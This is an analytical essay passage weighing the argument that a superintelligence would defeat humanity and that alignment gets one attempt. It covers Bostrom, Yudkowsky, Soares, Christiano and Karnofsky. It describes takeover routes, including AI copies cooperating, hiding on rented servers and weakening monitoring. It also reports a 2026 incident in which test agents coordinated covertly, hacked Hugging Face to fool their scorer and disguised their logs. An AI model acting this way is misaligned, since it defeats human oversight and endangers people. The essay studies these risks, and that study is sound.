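Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame particular design choices in the original model. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and began training with no information about which bins were adjacent. They used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so the model would learn to handle its own small errors. Their model then fitted ellipses to the orbits, much as Kepler had. When they also restricted it to the two most recent positions, they could read the Newtonian force from its internal activity almost exactly,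 with an R² of about 0.999.

These fixes are simple, which suggests that the original failure was not a basic limit of transformers. But two positions are exactly what Newton's equations need to predict the next one, so the researchers supplied part of the answer by imposing that restriction. They also had to know to look for force, because the model never wrote down a law. Vafa and colleagues point out that being able to read a quantity from inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it. The ellipse-fitting version made better long-range predictions than the Newtonian one, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have chosen the version without the law.

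Developers often choose accurate predictions over theories that people can read, according to Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*. Early programs for scientific discovery searched for explicit equations. The best-known recent ones, such as AlphaFold for protein shapes and GraphCast for weather, make excellent predictions without producing such theories. Shalyt and colleagues think this reflects what developers want more than any law about AI.

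One classification sorts discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks. AI has produced examples of the first two, but the classification has a question mark in place of an AI-made framework. One new equation came from particle physics in February 2026. People chose the problem and a model found a much simpler formula for the result, according to a research roundup by Anthropic (2026).

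A machine in conflict with humanity wouldn't need to explain its theories to anyone, so accurate predictions might be enough. But Shalyt and colleagues argue that pure prediction works best where data are plentiful, while new fundamental physics often starts where data are scarce. So although AlphaFold is evidence that AI can be very useful without an explicit theory, it is poor evidence that AI could manage with very little data.

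### Zahavy's case against language models

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that language models could not have invented general relativity. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction is applying a known rule, such as knowing that rain wets the street, seeing rain, and concluding that the street is wet. Induction is inferring a rule from many cases, such as seeing wet streets on many rainy days and concluding that rain wets streets. Abduction is proposing an explanation, such as seeing a wet street and guessing that it rained. Zahavy thinks language models are good at induction and rapidly getting better at deduction, but can't propose new explanations of the kind Einstein found.

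His argument against induction is that a system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost none to reduce in Einstein's position. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that inertial and gravitational mass are equal, and astronomers thought an undiscovered planet might explain the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Deduction wouldn't have worked either, because it needs premises to start from.

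Einstein got an essential premise of general relativity by imagining a person falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity, and a physicist in an accelerating box, who would seem to feel it. Zahavy believes that imagining these scenes depended on physical experience, which a model trained on text lacks. He suggests that AI systems might get a substitute from "world models", simulated environments where they can act and see what happens.

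Zahavy thinks a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity if it started from Einstein's physical assumptions, and that an AI could notice that Maxwell's fixed speed of light contradicts Newton's absolute time. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might*, he accepts that language models can choose the most plausible explanation from a set of known candidates, as a doctor does when diagnosing a disease, but not that they can invent an explanation for which no words exist yet.

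That claim is much narrower than the paper's title, and it has several problems. A contradiction between two successful theories is evidence that something is wrong, and an AI could search for a way to remove it even if every prediction were accurate. The equality of inertial and gravitational mass was an unexplained coincidence in Newton's theory, and physicists had written about it for centuries. An AI could ask what would follow if the equality were exact without ever experiencing a fall.

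Zahavy adds that an AI looking for the simplest description of its data might prefer an extra planet to curved space, because the new mathematics complicates the description before simplifying it. This is a problem for a system that improves its theories in small steps, but much less so for one that can explore a complicated idea for a while before judging it, as Einstein did for years.

Einstein reported that he thought in images and sensations, but one person's account doesn't show that this was the only way to find the theory. Zahavy also relies on the orbit experiment by Vafa and colleagues, but the later work by Liu and colleagues suggests that much of the model's failure in that experiment came from how it received its data.

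Zahavy names ARC-AGI as a benchmark that tests part of the leap. A solver has to infer a hidden rule from two to five pairs of coloured grids, which he says takes abduction but not physical simulation. The strongest models now score highly on the original version.

These puzzles are far easier than discovering general relativity, since people designed them and ordinary people can solve them. But the scores are evidence that language models can infer unfamiliar rules from a few examples. Zahavy's argument is more convincing as a description of what language models had achieved by January 2026 than as a proof of what they can never do.

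### What a superintelligence would add

By definition, a superintelligence could do what Einstein did with the evidence he had. If today's systems fail these tests, that is some reason to think superintelligence is further away, but it doesn't limit what a superintelligence could do once it existed. Step 2 is the stronger claim that a superintelligence would need far less evidence than people do.

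If a model today found general relativity from the books of 1911, it would be drawing on centuries of measurements, including the pendulum experiments and the records of Mercury's orbit. That would show that a great deal of undiscovered physics can be worked out from a large library, which is worrying enough, but it wouldn't show that three video frames could replace the library. Albert's worlds are also much easier to work out than the real one. Each has about five rules and simulated instruments, and the designers made sure there was something to find.

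A more useful test would limit the number of experiments and see how many rules each new generation of models could still find. Suppose a world has 1,000 equally likely sets of rules and each experiment has two possible outcomes. No method can identify the right set in fewer than about ten experiments on average. If successive models needed 200, then 80, then 30, greater intelligence would be reducing the number of experiments needed. A model that needed only 12 would have almost no room to improve, because even a superintelligence would need about ten. Ten experiments might take a few seconds in a simulation, but if each one meant growing cells for a month, they could take most of a year unless the machine could run them in parallel.

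## Whether superior knowledge would decide a confrontation

Step 3 of the argument is that humans would lose any confrontation with the AI. The first two steps don't guarantee this, because the AI could win through superior knowledge only if it could act on that knowledge in time. Even an AI that could learn physics from a handful of experiments would begin in a data centre that people own and supply with electricity.

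### Decisive strategic advantage

The lead that such an AI might gain is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in *Superintelligence* (2014). It means a lead in technology or other resources large enough for its holder to take over the world. The EA Forum reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that whether a lead is decisive depends on the opposition. A single modern army might have been able to conquer the world in the year 1000, but it could not conquer today's world.

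The entry also notes that domination can be much harder than destruction, because a ruler may have to withstand every later attack. If an AI started a war that killed most people and destroyed its own data centres, it would not have had a decisive strategic advantage, but humans would still have lost. Step 3 therefore requires less than Bostrom's definition does.

In *Superintelligence 7*, an online reading group led by KatjaGrace (2014) discussed Bostrom's chapter and argued over whether anyone in history has had such an advantage. One member suggested Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Others objected that European diseases killed many of the conquistadors' opponents and that large numbers of local rebels joined the Spanish. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, answered that an AI could get human help too, perhaps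 by advising one side in a war between human powers. If he is right, the conquests are evidence that a small force can win by exploiting its opponents' divisions, which takes knowledge of people and politics more than knowledge of physics.

The atomic bomb is a better test of what new physics can do. Only the United States had the bomb from 1945 to 1949, and one member of the group thought the country could have used this monopoly to dominate the world. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. The physicists who built the bomb understood it better than anyone, but the government owned it. KatjaGrace pointed out that even if the United States could have taken over the world, the small team that built the bomb would have found it hard to do so themselves.

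In the same discussion, Paul Christiano estimated that if a project with a billion-dollar budget became 1,000 times as productive, it would still have fewer resources than the world's armed forces. At 10,000 times, it would have a modest share of world output. He thought a company that grew rich this way was more likely to have its assets seized than to take other people's. He agreed that a very fast jump in capability could produce a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it surprised the world, but he saw little reason to expect such an advantage otherwise.

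AI projects now start with much more money. Chan and colleagues note that AI companies are investing a larger share of American output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. A project that started with 100 billion dollars would need to become only 100 times as productive to match Christiano's project after a 10,000-fold increase.

### The escape in the story

The second half of *That Alien Message* describes how a prisoner with no factories or weapons might win. The aliens begin teaching the humans in their simulation to say "rock", and the humans conclude that their captors are not very bright. Human psychologists work out how such creatures might have evolved and how to persuade them. The humans all agree to act stupid so the aliens won't notice their own mistake.

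Once the aliens provide a way to reply, the humans need about thirty minutes of alien time to study them and talk their way onto the alien internet. After five more minutes learning how the network works, they easily break into its computers. They read a few physics papers and learn far more from the aliens' experiments than the aliens had. They design molecular machines in a simulation and trick aliens into making the first ones. Those machines build better machines, and the aliens never suspect anything.

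The humans in the story live through half a billion years in three alien days, so they think about 60 billion times faster than their captors. When they spend a century on one hard problem in molecular design, about a twentieth of a second passes for the aliens.

Even with this huge advantage, the escape takes three days. The thirty-five minutes of persuasion and network study are less than 1 per cent of that time, and the humans can fit as much thinking as they need into the rest. They presumably spend most of the three days waiting for slow connections, laboratories, deliveries and the machines themselves. The wait is short because the aliens already have laboratories that take orders and the humans' designs apparently work the first time. If the first design had failed and each new attempt had taken a month, a 60-billion-fold speed advantage would not have shortened that wait.

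### Molecular machines

Yudkowsky later gave molecular machines the same role in a real-world scenario. "AGI Ruin" describes microscopic machines that copy themselves using sunlight and air, spread around the Earth unnoticed, and kill everyone at the same moment. He presents this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, so he expects it would find a method at least as effective.

titotal, the physicist who criticised the passage about the apple, investigated the research behind this idea in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023). In the early 2000s, a group led by two theorists, Freitas and Merkle, set out to build a factory that could assemble objects molecule by molecule, including copies of itself. They planned four stages and expected to finish the first three by 2023 and sell working factories by 2030.

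Much of their work was about a tiny tool that would place two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tool has to hold the atoms while it carries them and then release them, but pulling it away tends to pull the atoms off the surface too. In one simulation, the better of two designs failed four times out of five. In a later, more detailed simulation, it succeeded every time, which titotal finds hard to believe.

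Only one team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, tried this in a laboratory. After ten months they had a few poor images of a diamond surface. Their microscope's very fine tip was hard to repair on diamond, so whenever it lost its shape they had to move it to a metal sample, restore it and move it back. They had more success after switching to silicon, but the project ended in the early 2010s without anyone placing those carbon atoms on diamond.

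One small, underfunded project is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could build. titotal doesn't claim that such machines are impossible, and thinks a new imaging technique might revive the research. The failure is less informative than its cause, a practical problem with microscope tips that the theorists could easily have missed even though they had published about a dozen papers. A better reasoner might have predicted this problem from published reports, but there are no reports on problems that nobody has run into yet.

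On the other side, a commenter on a sceptical post by bhauth accepted that the physical obstacles are real but was wary of assuming they can't be overcome. The commenter pointed out that ordinary bacteria already live everywhere from the clouds to our bloodstreams. Their existence proves that microscopic machines can copy themselves and spread, but not that anyone could design a new kind without trial and error, which evolution relied on for billions of years.

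Simulations could replace some of the trials. But with one of the standard accurate methods in chemistry, the computation required grows with the seventh power of the molecule's size, so a million times more computing power would allow molecules only about seven times larger. Faster methods exist but are less reliable, and a superintelligence might invent a better one. Yudkowsky's scenario assumes that a superintelligence could design a working molecular factory without a long series of experiments, but whether it could is an open question.

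### Experiments and factories take time

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that the speed of physical processes would still limit very capable AI. Cells take time to grow, and greater intelligence can't make animal experiments run much faster. He predicted that AI might compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. That is roughly a tenfold speed-up, even though he expected millions of copies of the system, each working about 10 to 100 times as fast as people. Chan and colleagues also say that AI systems better than humans at everything might not speed up technology very much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulations all take time.

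Suppose people would need ten years to develop a new technology, including three years of waiting for physical processes. An AI that thinks 100 times faster would cut the seven years of thinking to less than four weeks, but the three years of waiting would remain. The project would take about 3.07 years, which is only about 3.3 times as fast. Even an AI that thought infinitely fast would need three years.

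The usual reply is that a better thinker also needs fewer experiments. It can learn more from published results, as the humans in Yudkowsky's story do, choose experiments that settle more questions at once, and run many of them in parallel. If it removed three quarters of the waiting in the example, the project would take about ten months, making it roughly 12 times as fast. To make the project 100 times as fast, it would have to cut the waiting from three years to eleven days. Amodei accepts a version of this reply. He expects intelligence to be held back at first, then to find ways around more and more of the obstacles, though never all of them.

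The claim that a superintelligence needs little evidence matters most here. If it is true, the AI can avoid most of the waiting for experimental results, and its speed of thought becomes a large practical advantage. Otherwise, the AI has to build laboratories and wait, which gives people a chance to notice.

Delays can also hurt defenders more than attackers. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time. An AI trying only to do enormous damage might therefore need much less industrial capacity than one trying to rule.

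### Chaos and long-range plans

Some things can't be predicted even by a perfect reasoner. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculated that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the disks on the table. After twelve bounces, an initial error the size of an atom grows as large as the disks. Measuring the starting position a million times more precisely would extend the prediction by only eight or nine bounces, and quantum physics rules out perfect precision.

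Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, use results like this to argue against the assumption that a superintelligence's power would be practically unlimited. They consider a machine with any amount of intelligence and computing power, limited only by the laws of physics, so weaker machines can't do anything it can't.

Chaos does limit what a superintelligence could predict, but we can infer little from that about who would win a conflict. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that the limits are real but would not stop a superintelligence from outsmarting humanity. In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, one reader argued that a good planner would choose plans that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable. Using a stolen password, for example, doesn't require predicting the weather. Another reader, commenting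 on *You can't predict a game of pinball*, thought that control usually consists of avoiding situations that would take a genius to handle. Chaos also limits how well people can predict what the AI will do.

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman make a stronger version of the objection in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022). They argue that the further ahead a plan reaches, the less anyone can predict, so extra intelligence adds less and less to long-range strategy. For short-range work, such as writing code or analysing data, people can use AI tools that have no long-term goals. They therefore expect that people with good tools could hold their own against an AI with long-term plans.

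I doubt this would be much comfort if the tools were weaker than the opponent. A chess match that came up in KatjaGrace's reading group shows why.

 

In 2014 the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky, helped by an older program rated about 3050, played the best program of the day, rated 3290. The stronger program won 3.5 to 0.5. Based on the ratings alone, it would be expected to score about 3.2 out of 4, so the grandmaster's judgement made no visible difference. Four games are a tiny sample, and human judgement may count for more in politics than in chess. But Barak and Edelman's argument works only if people's tools are nearly as good as the AI they face and continue to serve their interests.

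### Chess with missing pieces

An AI in a data centre would enter a conflict with far fewer resources than humanity, rather like a chess player who begins without some of the pieces. Leela Chess Zero, a free chess program, has versions that specialise in playing with missing pieces. In fast games, it has beaten grandmasters after starting without a knight, and strong amateurs after starting without its queen. Humans do better when they have more time to think.

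Skill can therefore make up for a large material disadvantage, and the greater the difference in skill, the more material it can replace. But a chess player with only a king can't win at any level of skill, because a lone king can't give checkmate. Similarly, if an AI had no way to affect the world outside its computer, it couldn't win a confrontation, however intelligent it was.

Chess differs from a real conflict in several ways, some of which favour people and others the AI. Leela knows the rules exactly and practised on millions of games it could safely lose, while an AI in a real conflict would have to discover some of the rules and might not survive a single mistake. Outside chess, people can also switch off the computer. But chess players take turns, whereas a fast AI in a real conflict could act many times before anyone responded. It could also gain new resources during the conflict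 by earning money, stealing it or persuading people to change sides.

### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that AI systems could defeat humanity without being more intelligent than people or discovering new physics. He sets aside why they would attack and asks what would happen if AI systems with roughly human abilities cooperated against humanity.

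Using estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that the computers used to train the first human-level system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and research how to run more copies on each one.

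The more recent estimate by Chan and colleagues is lower, at 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Even the low end, 2 million, is about the size of the American armed forces, including reserves.

Karnofsky thinks AI systems would keep people from simply turning them off by finding somewhere safe to run before they did anything openly hostile. They might use payment, threats or promises to get people to rent servers for them, or they might use a company's own servers while appearing to do their normal work. He compares them to a population that doesn't revolt until it sees a real chance to win. There would probably be warning signs, but people often fail to prevent civil wars despite warning signs.

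Another objection is that many companies and governments would have AI, so none could overpower the rest. Karnofsky replies that this doesn't help if the AI systems cooperate against everyone else. His argument depends almost entirely on that cooperation. A hundred million AI copies would be far less dangerous if they distrusted each other, or if people could reward them for informing on each other.

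The copies would also need electricity and replacement parts. People run the power stations and chip factories, so an AI that killed everyone tomorrow would soon run short of both. It might keep a few machines going with solar panels and salvaged chips and slowly rebuild with robots, but that would be very risky. A patient AI would do better to wait until robots ran most of the economy. This route to defeating humanity is probably slower than the one in Yudkowsky's story, and it gives people more opportunities to notice and respond. But it also becomes easier as companies automate more work, which they already want to do.

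### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board.

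Cotra gives more detail in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). OpenAI had set up about 1,200 agents to work separately on tests of their hacking ability. They found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and formed large teams. About 700 joined the attack. (Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) puts the number on the message board at "thousands", which is higher than the investigators' count.)

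The agents had already found a general way to work out the answers to their tests, although Cotra had assumed that they wanted to steal them. They believed that an automated scorer would check whether they had used the intended method, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer so they could fool it. Some agreed to experiments that might make them fail their own tests, in order to help the group. Agents also tried to disguise their records, and about 7 per cent of the records the investigators examined contained commands that were not what they appeared to be. These attempts were small and fairly obvious, and the investigators found no case of an agent successfully rewriting its log afterwards.

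This is the best evidence so far for the cooperation that Karnofsky had to assume. Nobody told the agents to work together, and OpenAI had tried to keep them apart. The agents also needed no new science, because ordinary software weaknesses were enough.

This episode is much weaker evidence that AI systems could defeat humanity. The agents were trying to pass a test, and they made little effort to hide from people. They were all OpenAI's own agents doing similar tasks, so their cooperation doesn't show that systems from rival companies or agents with conflicting goals would cooperate. They broke into one company, which is very different from surviving a determined effort by governments to shut them down. One commenter on Cotra's post suggested a simpler description, that the agents were trying very hard to complete a task, and communicating and hiding information happened to be useful.

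Cotra is more pessimistic. She feels that the incident is more than halfway from the cheating researchers had documented six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thinks that within another six months, leading agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company. They could recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually gain control of its research. If governments and armies depended on the company's systems by then, the agents might also be able to seize physical power.

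Her forecast of a hidden operation is much better supported than her account of what would follow, because the agents have already shown several of the skills such an operation would require. The later stages depend on people failing to notice the operation for a long time while handing over more and more work. That could happen, but the incident provides little evidence either way.

### Whether the argument needs the claim about physics

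A superintelligence would not need to deduce physics from very little evidence to defeat humanity, so refuting the claim about the falling apple does not rule out that outcome. In Karnofsky's scenario, AI systems could win with skills that people already have, if the systems cooperated, found somewhere safe to run and eventually gained control of enough machines.

Deducing the physics would not be enough either, because the AI would still need a design that works, materials and equipment to build it, and enough time to finish before anyone stopped it. The physicists of 1945 understood nuclear fission, but that knowledge didn't give them control of the world.

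How much experimental evidence an AI would need mainly affects how much warning people would get. An AI that could design working technology with hardly any experiments might act before it had robots, money or many human allies. One that had to learn by trial and error would need laboratories and supplies for months or years, and people could look for those.

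## Whether speed leaves alignment only one attempt

If humans would lose a confrontation with a misaligned superintelligence, its developers have to align it before it can start one. Step 4 of the argument is that they will have only one attempt and almost no time to do so, and step 5 is that they will fail.

### The inference in "AGI Ruin"

Yudkowsky makes this part of the argument in "AGI Ruin" (2022), an essay on MIRI's website. Developers today correct an AI system by watching what it does, scoring it, and adjusting the system so that it scores better. He argues that they can't do this with a system able to defeat humanity, because if it behaves badly enough, nobody will be left to score it. So they have to develop their methods on weaker systems.

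The methods then have to work on a system that could defeat humanity. Developers could try to avoid this by building only weak systems, but Yudkowsky expects that within two years of the first developer being able to build a dangerous AI, five more will be able to. A weak system would not stop them from building one.

The last premise is that nobody can correct a failure at that level. Yudkowsky thinks nearly all of the danger comes from this.

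Whether a system has reached the dangerous level depends on its access to the world as well as its intelligence. An AI that can design molecular machines has reached it if the developers have asked it to build some, or if it could get onto the internet without permission and pay a stranger to mix the ingredients. An AI that could break into enough computers to build something more capable than itself has also reached it. The developers might not know in advance which test was the critical one.

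To conclude from these premises that the one attempt will fail, Yudkowsky also has to show that a dangerous AI would differ from the tested ones in ways that would stop the alignment methods from working.

One of Yudkowsky's reasons is that a sufficiently capable AI might deceive its testers by behaving well because it understands that it is being tested. He guesses that this problem would appear about halfway through the sequence of alignment problems that superintelligence brings. If so, about half of the problems would first appear in systems that might already be hiding them.

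Some situations are also hard to test safely. Developers can't find out what an AI would do with a real chance to overpower them unless they give it one. They can stage a fake chance and train the AI not to take it, but Yudkowsky expects such training to produce superficial patches that would break in a superintelligence.

He also gives a numerical example in which two dozen things change between the systems whose failures people survive and those whose failures kill them. Developers notice early signs of twelve changes and foresee another six. That leaves six that nobody has prepared for, and the fixes for the other eighteen still have to work the first time. If each fix had a 90 per cent chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that all eighteen worked would be 15 per cent. At 99 per cent each, it would be 83 per cent. But the fixes might not be independent, since one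 good idea could solve several problems, and not every failure would be fatal.

Yudkowsky repeatedly points out that none of this makes alignment impossible in principle. He thinks that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He would also accept a powerful AI with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people.

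Yudkowsky expects the textbook's methods to be simple, like a past improvement in neural networks. For decades, most networks used a complicated function, the sigmoid, which carried the training signal badly through many layers. Researchers then replaced it with ReLU, which outputs the larger of its input and zero, and it worked much better. Yudkowsky fears that people will have only the equivalent of sigmoids when they make the critical attempt.

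Yudkowsky's forecast is partly about how hard people will try. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes his post from 1 April 2022, ostensibly a joke, in which he wrote that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard".

### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares, now the president of MIRI, gives a more specific reason to expect the methods to break. He predicts that some team will eventually build an AI that can master fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology without much training in them, and well enough to threaten the whole world more or less by itself. At the same moment, its good behaviour would turn out to have been shallow. Soares calls this a "sharp left turn".

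His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection optimised our ancestors for leaving descendants, and they evolved hunger and sexual desire, which usually helped them do so. When humans became intelligent enough to understand evolution, they didn't adopt leaving descendants as their goal. They kept the same desires and invented condoms, which let them have sex without having children. Their abilities carried over to situations their ancestors had never faced, such as flying to the Moon, but their behaviour no longer matched what natural selection had optimised them for.

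"AGI Ruin" explains why abilities and goals might diverge like this. Training corrects an AI's false beliefs because they make its predictions fail, but an AI with the wrong goal can do well in every test as long as that goal leads to good behaviour in the tests. Soares adds that many kinds of training teach the same general lessons about thinking accurately, whereas an accurate thinker can pursue almost any goal.

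He imagines a company called OpenMind that trains an AI in many games and simulations. The AI follows instructions in plain English. It lets certain characters remove it from a game, avoids stripping the landscape bare in Minecraft, and answers moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment was easy. Then the AI's abilities improve far beyond its training. Its training not to fool itself about bad news still works, because accurate beliefs help with any goal, but its training to accept shutdown fails, because being shut down would get in the way of nearly any goal.

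One case of evolution is limited evidence about machine learning. Paul Christiano thinks animal breeding is a better comparison, because developers can deliberately shape what they train. He thinks humans bred for friendliness and obedience would quite likely be friendly and obedient across the current range of human behaviour, though the breeding might stop working far beyond that range.

Others argue that alignment generalises further than capabilities do. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* presents both cases and tries to reconcile them, partly by noting that the two sides assume different amounts of supervision. That seems right, though incomplete. People have many more chances to notice an AI's goals drifting if they check it every few minutes than if it learns and acts alone for months.

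Soares's prediction is also hard to test. He doesn't count a language model's good answers to moral questions as evidence either way, and he admits that people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting him until it is too late. He says he might change his mind if researchers understood intelligence better, or if AI passed certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, but he can't yet say which ones. This is a reason not to be very confident in his prediction, though it doesn't make him wrong.

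A sharp left turn wouldn't have to come from recursive self-improvement. Humans outstripped every other animal without being able to redesign their own brains, and Soares expects that an AI could do something similar. Evidence that self-improvement will be slow is therefore not enough to refute him.

### Fewer corrections and invisible failures

Speed reduces the number of corrections developers can make before a dangerous system arrives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they make one round of corrections a month, and each round removes 20 per cent of the remaining ways the system could fail. After three months, 51 per cent of the original ways would remain, compared with 0.03 per cent after three years.

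This works only for failures that developers can see. Suppose a system has 100 possible failures, and ten of them appear only once it can defeat humanity. After three months, 46 of the 90 visible failures remain, as do all ten invisible ones. After three years, the visible ones are almost certainly gone, but the other ten remain. The extra time has made the system much safer, but not safe enough if any one of those ten would be fatal.

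More time could still help with the ten indirectly. Researchers might use it to develop a theory that predicts them, or to produce them deliberately in a weaker system. Yudkowsky accepts that this could work in principle, but he thinks it sounds hard. It probably is, because researchers would have to foresee all the fatal problems, reproduce each one in a realistic form, and find solutions that still work in the more capable system.

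Speed can also keep developers from seeing a failure in time, because they may skip the capability level at which it would have appeared. Suppose a system becomes dangerous at a capability of 100, and a certain failure first appears at 80. Developers who raise capability by 10 at a time will see the failure before the system becomes dangerous. If they go straight from 60 to 120, the system will already be dangerous by the time they can see it.

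The size of each step matters more than the total time taken. A project that took only small steps over three months might be safer than one that made a single large jump after three years. But fast progress tends to make the steps larger, because people have time to examine fewer systems along the way.

Yudkowsky expects a sudden gain in capability to break many safeguards at about the same time. He again points to human history. By his account, people took up farming about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year period, and farming alone didn't break the connection between their behaviour and reproduction. Contraception and the rest of modern technology came in a short burst near the end of that period.

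### What weaker systems could teach

In 2018, Christiano argued that weaker AI would transform the world before anyone built a superintelligence. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even this would be fast by ordinary standards, since doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year. He reasoned that a worse version of a technology is easier to build, and that a somewhat worse AI would have almost as much impact as a better one. He acknowledged that nuclear weapons were the biggest exception to this pattern.

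Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed that argument at length in 2021. Christiano thought the best argument against his view was that humans have achieved far more than chimpanzees despite having similar brains. He didn't find it convincing, because evolution didn't select chimpanzees for scientific ability. Companies do try to make each AI system useful, so he thought a system just short of human ability should already be worth a great deal.

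If he was right, people would already have a lot of experience with capable AI by the time they faced a superintelligence. But an acceleration mostly confined to AI research, which Cunningham and colleagues think is more likely in the near term, could produce very capable systems before weaker ones had changed much of the rest of the economy. In that case, only a few companies would have that experience.

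In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to "AGI Ruin", Christiano concedes that AI systems could take power abruptly, with little opportunity for resistance. He expects years to pass between AI having a large impact and the world becoming unrecognisable, but sees a real chance that it takes only months. He also agrees that companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so circumstances won't force them to solve it until it is too late.

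Christiano accepts that the first critical attempt has to succeed, but he thinks Yudkowsky often shifts from that claim to the claim that nobody can learn from earlier failures, which Christiano rejects. Researchers already have small models of alignment failures, theoretical questions they can't yet answer, and goals they can't yet meet for understanding how AI systems work internally.

Christiano also doubts that developers would ever need an alignment method to keep working through one enormous jump in intelligence, because they can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases. He doesn't expect an AI to hide its abilities until it is ready to attack, because training favours systems that do impressive things. Developers would therefore see AIs do slightly less impressive things before any AI could design molecular machines. This argument is stronger against hidden abilities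 than against hidden goals, since an AI could do impressive work for years while hiding its goals.

He argues that researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, they die regardless of what other problems it was hiding. If they solve it, they can see those problems and work on them. So the fact that deception hides other problems doesn't by itself make success less likely.

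This is a good reply if enough time remains after researchers solve deception. If they solved it a week before the first dangerous system arrived, they would have only that week to find and fix the problems that deception had hidden. They might also believe they had solved it when they hadn't. "AGI Ruin" warns that training an AI against a detector of bad thoughts partly rewards bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

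The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 supports Christiano's claim that some failures appear early. OpenAI's agents disguised some of their records, and outside investigators were able to study how they did it, long before such agents could defeat humanity. The attack is evidence only about attempts that people noticed. Christiano has since forecast much faster progress, which would leave less time to learn from weaker systems but wouldn't make their failures less informative.

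### Whether the argument needs a fast takeoff

Yudkowsky and Soares made the pessimistic case to a general audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Clara Collier objected in her review for Asterisk magazine, *More Was Possible* (2025), that their case depends on a fast takeoff and that they barely defend this assumption.

Collier disputed the book's claim that "humanity only gets one shot at the real test". She says this claim assumes that existing AI systems are so different from a superintelligence that studying them can't teach us anything. She thinks people will have more than one attempt if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast. She points out that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, and that it has spent plenty of time there. Yudkowsky answered an earlier version of the review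 by denying that his arguments depend on a fast takeoff, but Collier still thinks they do.

A longer reply, *Contra Collier on IABIED* (IABIED is short for the book's title), uses the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. If astronomers detected it late, people might have only one chance to deflect it, because a failure would kill everyone. That would be true even though everything engineers had learned from earlier spacecraft would be relevant. Similarly, practice on weaker AI systems is useful, but it isn't an attempt at aligning one that can take over the world.

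The reply also points out that in the book's scenario, AI systems can't improve themselves much until after humanity has lost control. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote it that way to show that their argument doesn't need an intelligence explosion. Continuous progress can also be fast. *AI 2027*, a well-known forecasting scenario, extends existing trends and arrives at an intelligence explosion that kills everyone.

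In a comment under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier agreed that she had overstated the role of the intelligence explosion. She still held that the book's scenario requires a radical discontinuity between the first artificial general intelligence and earlier systems.

The reply is right that gradual progress doesn't add attempts, but Collier's objection still counts against confidence that the only attempt will fail. If the last safe system closely resembles the first dangerous one, a method that works on one will probably work on the other. A pessimist who is nearly certain of failure needs a reason to think the lessons wouldn't carry over. A fast takeoff would be one, and so would a sharp left turn or successful deception during a slow takeoff.

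Yudkowsky has compared the problem to raising a dragon in a city. Once the dragon is big enough to burn the city down, everything its keepers learned when it was a baby has to apply to the adult, whether it took a day or a decade to grow. He adds that raising a hundred dragons that grow at slightly different rates would not remove the problem.

That is true, but we can't infer from the comparison how likely the lessons are to fail. That depends in large part on whether AI systems would start plotting against people at about the same level of capability at which they could win, and there is no obvious reason why they would. Many people are intelligent enough to plot against others, but no individual is intelligent enough to overpower humanity.

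If AI systems began plotting well before they were capable enough to succeed, developers could catch them, try out remedies, and see whether the plotting stopped. If they began well after that point, there would be a period when very capable systems weren't plotting and might help with alignment research. The pessimistic case is most convincing if systems begin plotting close to the capability level at which they could succeed.

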